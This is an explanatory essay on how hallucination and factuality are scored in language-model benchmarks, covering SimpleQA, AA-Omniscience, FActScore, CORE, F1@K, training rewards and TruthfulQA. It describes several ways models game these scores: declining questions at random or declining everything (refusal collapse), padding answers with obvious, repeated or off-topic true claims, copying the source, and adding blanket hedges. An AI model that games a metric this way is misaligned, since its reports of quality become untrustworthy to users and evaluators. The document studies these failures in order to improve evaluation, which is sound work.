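These bounds describe a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to decline, and Kalai and colleagues accept that many techniques reduce hallucination. They argue that developers judge these techniques by accuracy, which often falls when a model declines more, and that this discourages adoption. The incentive is real, but their paper doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, although it is less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

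### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to charge for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). If an evaluator wants the model to answer only when it is more than *t* likely to be right, the penalty must be

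$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

An evaluator can create the same incentive by rewarding refusals, with 1 point for a right answer, *t* for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version, so the two always rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues prefer rewarding refusals because it is easier to explain. If a refusal earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

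Graders have usually applied penalties without telling the model beforehand. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, a grader might tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the grader would tell it to make its best guess. A model given the rule can guess only when appropriate, as students do.

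A test at one threshold shows only whether the model puts an answer above or below *t*, but tests at many thresholds reveal much more. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence *c* exceeds *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score on a question, in the version that rewards refusals, is

$$\int_0^1 s_t\,dt \;=\; \frac{1 + y - (c-y)^2}{2}$$

with *y* equal to 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is the Brier score, so testing at every threshold amounts to a Brier score with a bonus for accuracy. The truthful model in the 100-question example averages 0.751, and a model that always acts as if its confidence were 62% averages 0.692. A model that is deliberately wrong on the weak questions, with a confidence of zero, averages 0.743. It beats the truthful model on the Brier score alone, but the accuracy bonus reverses the order.

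### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with default settings. The technique was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it declined.

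The table shows the results in per cent. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalised score at *t* = 0.5. To get the percentage of wrong answers, subtract the net score from accuracy. In the last two rows, the question included the scoring rule.

| Per cent of questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
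| Right, no check | 71 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| Right, with check | 61 | 42 | 36 | 34 |
| Wrong, no check | 28 | 44 | 47 | 30 |
| Wrong, with check | 9 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Net score, no check | 43 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Net score, with check | 52 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| Net score, rule stated, no check | 46 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| Net score, rule stated, with check | 55 | 30 | 26 | 17 |

The check reduced accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer it removed. It also did much better than declining at random. With the check, Gemini attempted 70% of the questions instead of 99%, answering 61% of all questions correctly and 9% incorrectly. If it had declined as many questions at random, it would have answered about 50% correctly and 20% incorrectly.

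Stating the rule without the check raised Grok's net score from 2 to 22, about as much as the check did when the rule was unstated. Only the question text changed, so Grok must have had some usable ability to identify doubtful answers that it had not been using.

With the rule stated, the technique improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt it. However, the technique used at zero was different. A consistency check that ends in a refusal can't help when refusals earn nothing, so they replaced it with a prompt to pick the better of two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. This is sensible when the rule rewards guessing, but a developer could also use it to raise ordinary accuracy.

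The models also answered too often when the stated threshold was high. In all cases but one, they declined more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90%, every model without the check still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. These figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI published in 2025, probably because the settings were different. When the question told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

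This second run tests whether GPT-5-mini's refusals were well chosen. When it answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had originally attempted. Had it declined the same number at random, it would have got about 8% of all questions right instead of 16%. So its low error rate, cited earlier, came partly from declining questions it was more likely to get wrong, which the published error rate alone could not establish.

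### Four policies on one hundred questions

When refusals carry no penalty, a model can improve some scores by declining questions indiscriminately. The table shows four policies for the model from the 100-question example: answering everything, declining the 40 weak questions, declining 40 questions at random, and declining all 100.

| | Answer all | Decline weak 40 | Decline random 40 | Decline all |
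|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 54 | 37 | 0 |
| Wrong | 38 | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 38% | 6% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong, of attempted | 38% | 10% | 38% | undefined |
| Wrong, of wrong plus declined | 100% | 13% | 36% | 0% |
| Right minus wrong | 24 | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| Penalised score, *t* = 0.1 | 58 | 53 | 35 | 0 |
| Penalised score, *t* = 0.75 | −52 | 36 | −31 | 0 |

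Random refusals cut the share of wrong answers among all questions from 38% to 23%, and the share among wrong plus declined from 100% to 36%. The error rate among attempted questions stays at 38%, so the answers users get are no more reliable. But a model can lower this rate by attempting only a few very easy questions, and the rate is undefined if the model attempts none. Declining every question gives a perfect 0% on the other two rates.

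The penalised scores work better because they also count right answers. At *t* = 0.1, answering everything is best, since even the weak questions have a 20% chance of being answered correctly. At any threshold between 20% and 90%, it is best to decline only the 40 weak questions. Above 90%, the model should decline everything, because even its strong answers fall below the threshold.

Still, random refusals improve the score at *t* = 0.75, from −52 to −31. Declining at random reduces the numbers of right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so it moves the score towards zero. A model with a negative score can therefore always improve by refusing at random, and improves most by refusing everything. Training on such a score can lead to refusal collapse, in which the model declines nearly every question. An evaluator should compare a penalised score with what the same model would get by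 declining the same number of questions at random. Risk-coverage curves extend this comparison to every level of coverage.

The rate that divides by wrong plus declined can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model that declines the weak 40 learns to answer 20 of them correctly. It now has 74 right, 6 wrong and 20 declined. It makes the same number of errors as before, but its hallucination rate rises from 13% to 23% because the denominator falls from 46 to 26.

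### AA-Omniscience in practice

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard uses this last rate as its hallucination rate, but also counts partly right answers in the denominator. It also reports accuracy and a net index, which is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per hundred questions. In September 2026, the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net index, at 44.

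MiniCPM5-1B achieved its hallucination rate of 1% by rarely answering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it declines the vast majority of questions and has a net score of −1, which means about one more wrong answer than right ones per hundred questions. Together, the net score and the hallucination rate imply an accuracy of about 1% at most. The two figures date from May and September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a minor update to several evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, in between, but small changes in grading wouldn't change this conclusion.

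The same developer released a slightly larger model, MiniCPM5-2B, in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempts 29% of the questions and gets 8% of all questions right, for a net score of −12. The table compares both models with Qwen3.5 9B, a larger open model that answers far more often, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy. All figures come from the original version of the benchmark. Where Artificial Analysis doesn't give the share of wrong answers, it is calculated from accuracy and net score.

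| Per cent | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right plus wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 or less | about 1 | 1 | over 50 | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | 20 | 22 | 71 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73 | 26 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16 | 69 | 82 | 81 | −53 |

Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate clearly, but the rate differs from the chance that an answer is wrong, which is what most people would take it to mean. MiniCPM5-2B has a hallucination rate of only 22%, yet about seven in ten of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about a quarter for Claude Fable 5.1, which has a hallucination rate of 73%.

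At least one reader did misread the result. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether it was real, called MiniCPM5-1B almost ideal for retrieving knowledge and offered to add its top ranking to the project's description. A reply, apparently from the developers at OpenBMB, explained that a small model can get such a rate by often refusing to answer, and that the result should not be read as state-of-the-art knowledge. The reply recommended reading it together with answer rate and accuracy, and said this was why the developers had not advertised it.

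Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest posture. For a model this small, it may also be the right policy. Its peers score between −70 and −89, which means they can't be right on more than about 15% of the questions. If a model knows that little and the threshold is 50%, declining nearly everything is close to the best it can do. But a model that declined every question on any subject would get almost the same score. To find out whether MiniCPM5-1B is such a model, an evaluator would have to ask it easier questions as well and see whether it answers them.

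The net index is harder to top with refusals than the hallucination rate, but refusing every question scores zero, which was once competitive. When Artificial Analysis first published the benchmark, only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have come fourth. The leaders now score far above zero, so refusals help mainly weaker models.

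In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become saturated, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. A different model leads on each of the three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. MiniCPM5-1B is no longer among the models with the lowest hallucination rates, but it may not have been tested on the new version, since Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* page lists no result for it on the current Intelligence Index.

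The new version also checks whether models have learned the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so memorised questions are unlikely to distort the ranking much. The check can't detect excessive refusals, because they affect both sets alike.

### When fewer errors do mean a better model

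A lower hallucination rate is easy to interpret when accuracy stays the same. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Any score that penalises wrong answers favours Llama, however large the penalty, because it had just as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are harder to rank with their default behaviour, because o4-mini had more right answers and more wrong ones. Which of them is better depends on how heavily a wrong answer should count against a model.

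The scoring in *KGHaluBench* shows how hard it is to remove the incentive to guess. Each question asks for a short overview of a subject, such as the actor Robin Williams, including three facts such as occupation, place of birth and children. Each correct fact earns one point, and a model that declines the whole question gets one point out of three. Before any adjustment for difficulty, a model should therefore attempt a question if it expects to get more than one fact right, which corresponds to a threshold of one third. Within an attempt, however, facts are graded on accuracy alone, so leaving one out counts the same as getting it wrong. A model that knows only the occupation loses no points by inventing a birthplace and some children.

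### Whether to change the main scores or add new tests

Kalai and colleagues want to change the evaluations that already dominate leaderboards. Their 2025 OpenAI preprint compares two imaginary models that are identical except that one signals its uncertainty and the other always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher on every test marked right or wrong. One good hallucination test can't make up for lower scores on all the others, and the preprint cites a Stanford report which found that such tests "have struggled to gain traction". Kalai and colleagues also found that HELM, a large collection of evaluations from Stanford, includes tests that accept "I don't know", but the headline leaderboard they examined left them out.

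Artificial Analysis built a separate test, AA-Omniscience, and then made it part of its main ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as one of nine evaluations in the current Intelligence Index. This gives developers a reason to care about wrong answers without anyone having to rescore old benchmarks, which would break comparisons with earlier results. However, any of the other eight evaluations that mark a refusal as wrong will still reward guesses. An evaluator can combine this approach with adding an open rubric to existing tests, which takes little work, and can publish the old accuracy figure next to the new one.

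It is harder to agree on who should set the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't set the size of the penalty. A net score implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that this threshold suits every case. Some wrong answers do more harm than others. For example, inventing the capacity of a lift is more harmful than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

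The choice of penalty can decide which model wins. On the new version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it got 68% right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. If both kept giving the same answers, Fable would lead at thresholds below about 35% and Carbon would lead above that. Gemini 4 Argon is outside the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be higher than about 48%, and it would overtake Carbon only at thresholds above roughly 80%. An evaluator who sets the penalty after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner, which is a good reason to fix several penalties in advance and publish the score for each.

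Open rubrics state the penalty in the question, so a model doesn't have to guess it. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions by default and 1.5% when told to guess, so a model's behaviour under a stated rule may not predict what users see without one. An evaluator needs to test the model both with a stated rule, to see whether it can adjust, and without one, to see what it does by default. Three of the four people who wrote the proposal worked at OpenAI, whose newer small model scores lower than its predecessor on ordinary accuracy but higher under an open rubric. Their employer doesn't affect the arithmetic, but evaluators outside the company should choose the penalties.

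Whether users would accept more refusals is largely an open question. The SimpleQA experiment involved no users. Its questions are also obscure, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican general was vice president, so ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer refusals. The harm from a refusal also depends on whether the user has another source. Someone who can look up the answer in a minute loses little, but someone who can't might prefer a guess with a 20% chance of being right, provided the model labels it as a guess. A test that scores answers only as right, wrong or declined can't give credit for a labeled guess, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

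### Reading developers' figures

Developers report these results in different forms, some of which don't show how often the model declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using accuracy as the headline figure on SimpleQA. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the net score. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of its two small models gave the shares of questions each model got right, got wrong and declined. This form is the most useful because a reader can compute every other score from it.

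Any two independent figures are usually enough to work out the rest. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions were declined or answered partly right. If a developer reports accuracy and an AA-Omniscience-style hallucination rate, multiplying that rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of wrong answers. A single figure is not enough, because a net score of 24 could come from the model that answers all 100 questions and gets 38 wrong, or from one that answers only 24 and gets them all right.

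## Scoring long answers and hedged wording

A short factual answer is right or wrong, but a biography or a page of medical advice is usually a mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their score, also called FActScore, set the pattern for grading long answers. A grader splits the answer into claims that each carry one piece of information, checks each claim against a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports:

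$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 subjects this way. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they built an automatic version in which a language model checks each claim against retrieved passages. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

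The evaluator picks what a short question tests, but what gets tested in a long answer depends on which claims the model includes. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure recall, which is how much of the relevant information an answer covers. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

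The score also leaves out refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT 0.5%. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would fall from about 16 points to 8. Models could also raise their scores by stopping early, since claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those at the start. Two open models of the same size, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46, so Vicuna produced more than twice as many true facts and more than twice as many false ones. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score.

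### Six biographies from the same knowledge

Suppose the model from the 100-question example is writing a lawyer's biography and has ten claims to offer. Six each have a 0.9 probability of being true, and the other four each have a 0.2 probability. The table shows six biographies the model could write and the average number of supported claims in each. The last column leaves out repeated, obvious and off-topic claims.

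| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | Useful true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 10 | 6.2 | 62% | 6.2 |
| The six strong claims | 6 | 5.4 | 90% | 5.4 |
| One strong claim | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| All ten, plus one strong claim repeated ten times | 20 | 15.2 | 76% | 6.2 |
| All ten, plus ten obvious claims ("she was a person") | 20 | 16.2 | 81% | 6.2 |
| One strong claim, then 19 true facts about the law | 20 | 19.9 | over 99% | 0.9 |

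The second biography is arguably an improvement, because it drops four claims that were probably false and loses less than one true claim on average. The third has the same precision but is nearly useless. The last gets the best score although it contains almost no information about its subject.

Graders differ in how they treat digressions. In the human version of FActScore, annotators marked irrelevant facts separately, and those facts count against the model in the published figures. An automatic grader that only checks whether each claim is true would give an accurate digression full marks.

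### Removing obvious and repeated claims

Padding works on real graders. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, wrote a few biographies made up of obvious statements and a few that repeated easy facts. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce more in each style, then trained it and the much older GPT-2 on the results. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a filter of their own called CORE:

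| FActScore, per cent | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal biographies | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing normally. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs some knowledge of the subject to have a true fact to repeat.

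CORE sits between splitting and checking. It first gives each claim *c* a weight for how informative it is:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid h)$$

Here *h* is something true of almost any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists", and a separate model estimates the probability. A claim that is 99% likely given *h* has a weight of about 0.01, while one that is 0.1% likely has a weight of about 7. CORE then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, which removes paraphrases. Subtracting a small amount from the weights of claims that already follow from *h* removes the obvious ones, and the grader checks only the claims that remain.

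In a second test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in good biographies false, then added filler from the trained models. With enough filler, the altered versions scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

One drawback of the filter is that it lowered the score of normal answers on medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Its accuracy also depends on the models that judge implication and probability. The filter doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography with one informative claim would still score 90% in the example above.

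### Requiring a number of facts

LongFact, a benchmark whose questions call for several paragraphs, addresses omission by adding a recall term. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, its score assumes that a reader wants *K* supported facts. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, precision is *S*/*T*, and recall is *S*/*K* up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

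$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2S}{T+K} \quad \text{when } S \le K$$

The second form implies that adding a claim with probability *p* of being true raises the score, on average, when *p* exceeds *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. A model scoring 60% can therefore expect to gain by including any claim it believes is more than 30% likely to be true. Once an answer has *K* supported facts, recall can't rise further, so a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer.

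In the biography example with *K* set to 10, and using the average numbers of supported claims, all ten claims score 62%, the six strong ones 68% and the single claim 16%, which is a sensible order. But if the grader counts every true claim, the padded biographies score higher, with 90% for obvious claims and over 99% for the digression about the law. When Jiang and colleagues tested SAFE, the automatic grader built for LongFact, it gave Mistral's obvious biographies a precision of 84.8% and its normal ones 61.7%. A recall term that counts supported facts can therefore increase the gain from padding, unless something like CORE first removes the empty claims.

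The choice of *K* matters as well. *HalluLens* reports a score for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 when *K* is 64 and 66.4 when *K* is 178. If nearly all of its answers had at least 64 supported facts, the two scores imply about 93 such facts per answer. That is more than enough for the lower *K*. Under the higher *K*, the model could have raised its score by writing nearly twice as much, even if the user had asked a simple question and wanted only five facts.

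### Factual precision as a training reward

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and the reward models used in training do the same job and share the same weaknesses. For instance, when researchers rewarded early text generators for using the same words as a reference text, the generators learned to produce clumsy language that scored well.

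Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of a factuality reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using VeriScore, a grader that extracts verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search. They first had the model write ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The new reasoning format they taught at the same time may have caused some of that fall.

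They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward made of three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The first part is nearly factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer to the same question. Setting *λ* or *μ* to zero removes the corresponding part. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

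| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
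| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding only precision greatly improved factuality but made the answers less helpful. Adding the detail term strengthened both effects. The model with the best precision in the table also had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

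Supported facts in the table rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under the precision reward, although Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision alone teaches models to write much shorter, less detailed answers. One reason for the rise may be the 1 they added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It gives a single correct claim a reward of only 0.5, and fifty correct claims 0.98, so it mildly penalises very short answers.

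Adding the relevance term reversed most of the damage. Precision was less than two points lower than with the precision-only reward, and the win rate rose above 50%. Chen and colleagues report this version, which has no detail term, as their main model. A large detail term brought the problem back. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, adding a claim without the detail term raises the expected reward if the claim is at least 73% likely to be true. With *λ* at 0.1, the threshold drops to about 65%, because the detail term adds a small reward for each additional true claim, whether or not it is relevant.

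Models with similar factuality scores can have very different win rates. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with direct preference optimisation, an older method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the pairs by precision. This model reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported facts, close to the main model's 68.1% and 29.0, but its win rate was 37.8%, almost 17 points lower.

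The helpfulness results are limited because no people rated the answers. The final factuality scores come from VeriScore, which was also used in training, although with different underlying models. Precision rose most on the Factory-Hard benchmark, from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the main model's win rate there was only 47.1%.

*FARCA* (2026) addresses the accuracy of the reward itself and identifies "noisy factual credit assignment" as a main bottleneck. If a model gets one reward for a whole response, training strengthens the false claims in a good response along with the true ones, and the grader's mistakes add further noise. *FARCA* instead assigns credit to particular parts of the response, taking into account how reliable each check is, and reports better factuality without a loss of reasoning ability. This should help a model learn which claims were wrong, but even a perfectly accurate check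 would still approve true claims that don't help answer the question, such as irrelevant facts about immigration law.

### Summaries that copy their source

Min and colleagues point out that PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Copying is an even easier strategy in summarisation, where graders check whether the summary is *faithful*, meaning that the source text supports everything in it. *FEQA* (2020) observed that copying sentences keeps summaries largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as a model rephrases more.

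In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the apparent progress in faithfulness came from copying. They divided the training examples in each of two summarisation datasets into four groups, according to the share of summary words that also appear in the source. They then trained a separate copy of the model BART on each group, without trying to improve faithfulness, and had human raters judge the results. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news article's first sentence, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source and was faithful 72% of the time. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source and was faithful 89% of the time.

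These four models give a control curve, which shows how faithful a summariser should be at each level of copying. A new method has improved faithfulness only if it scores above the curve. Two published methods raised the ordinary model's faithfulness score on Gigaword from 83.3% to 87.2% and 86.3%, but they also copied more. Drawing a straight line between the control models gives expected scores of about 87.8% and 87.5% at their levels of copying, so neither method scored above the curve.

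Ladhak and colleagues built a selector that picks the least copied summary that still appears faithful. It scored 84.2% on faithfulness, lower than both earlier methods. But it copied only 65% of its words, and the control curve predicts a faithfulness score of about 82% at that level of copying. Ranked by faithfulness alone, this system comes last of the three, although it is the only one that does better than copying would explain.

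Copying is sometimes acceptable. A lawyer may prefer the exact words of a contract, and even a headline can reuse most of its source. The control curve doesn't show how much copying is right, but it prevents developers from presenting more copying as better understanding. Evaluators can apply the same method to long answers by comparing models at equal length or at an equal number of informative claims.

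Automatic judges of faithfulness add uncertainty to the scores. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were attributable to their source, and the models agreed with human judgements 70% to 74% of the time. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second model judge may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes instead of catching them.

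### The early case of "I have no comment"

Evaluators knew that an answer can be truthful but empty before they began to split text into claims. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, and they note that a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "No comment" every time. They therefore also score whether an answer is informative. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) gave its raters the same rule, under which "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative.

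With an ordinary prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave 20.4% true answers. A "helpful" prompt, which told it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, raised this to 58.1%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative, from which a user could learn something, rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The prompt still had some value because it cut false answers from about 80% to 42%.

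A question-answering model with 60 million parameters gave true answers to 58.0% of questions, level with the prompted GPT-3, which is nearly 3,000 times larger. But only 8.0% of the smaller model's answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues are best known for finding that larger models were less truthful. In the GPT-3 family, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest model to 20.4% for the largest, but the share that was both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%, because many of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative.

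### What a qualification rules out

There are many ways to qualify an answer without declining to give one, and some of them help the reader. "He was born in 1961 or 1962, more likely 1961" admits doubt but still excludes every other year. "He was born in the twentieth century" is safer but leaves a hundred years possible. Here, hedging means wording that lowers the risk of being marked wrong without telling the reader how likely the claim is.

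Two checks help tell them apart. The first is whether any possible fact would show the statement to be wrong, and the second is whether the wording changes with the model's actual uncertainty. "I may be wrong" is honest when a claim is doubtful, but if a model adds it to every answer, it is as uninformative as the constant 62% confidence in the 100-question example. If the model instead wrote "I'm confident" on the 60 strong questions and "this is a guess" on the 40 weak ones, a reader could soon learn to treat the two phrases differently.

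*Listing several answers* is informative if the list is short and the grader penalizes length. Suppose a model gives one birth year a 50% chance and another 30%. If the grader accepts any list containing the right year, the single guess scores 0.5 points on average, the pair scores 0.8, and a list of all possible years always gets the full point. If the grader divides the point by the number of years listed, the pair averages 0.4, and a longer list can never beat the best single guess. A grader that splits text into claims may have a similar effect by accident, since two incompatible years can't both be supported. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, plain precision gives it 50%, but CORE gives it zero because it selects the more informative combined claim, that the coin landed both heads and tails.

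"It depends" is uninformative unless the answer says what it depends on and how. TruthfulQA's graders gave a truth score of 0.8 to an answer about a penny falling from the Empire State Building. The answer expressed uncertainty but at least named a factor, suggesting that the effect would depend on the penny's speed. The graders gave "Voodoo dolls have many uses" a score of 0.2 for informativeness.

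*Blanket disclaimers* are hard for claim-based graders to score because they contain nothing to check about the subject. A grader that extracts only verifiable claims will probably ignore them. The people who checked FActScore's biographies marked as unsupported a statement that a person's life was not well documented. Claim-based scores also don't naturally account for "I think". If the grader reduces "I think she was born in 1961" to the bare claim, the hedge doesn't affect the score, however appropriate it was.

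TruthfulQA does give partial credit for doubt. A qualified true answer gets 0.8 for truth and a qualified false one 0.2, whereas plain answers get 1 and 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being true, adding "I'm not sure, but" pays off when

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) > p,$$

that is, when *p* is below 50%. Lin and colleagues also report a score that multiplies truth by informativeness. A qualified answer gets 0.7 for informativeness and a full plain answer 1, so on that score the qualification pays off only below about 24%. Their main percentages round each truth score up or down at 0.5, which removes the reward for doubt altogether. A qualified falsehood then counts as false and a qualified truth as true.

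### Whether wording follows the model's uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the second check into a measurement. They define the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the wording. To measure the model's internal confidence, they ask the same question twenty more times and count how many of the new answers don't contradict the original. For an answer that makes one claim,

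$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \lvert \text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence} \rvert.$$

If a model states a birth year without hedging and only 12 of the 20 new answers agree, its decisiveness is close to 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so it scores about 0.6. Hedging a claim that the model always repeats lowers the score in the same way. The plain average is easy to inflate, because a model that always sounds certain gets a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore give high, middling and low confidence levels equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

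They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models expressed no uncertainty and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When asked to convey any uncertainty in words, most improved only slightly. The best result was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. Even there, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence, with models hedging high-confidence answers and stating low-confidence ones without qualification.

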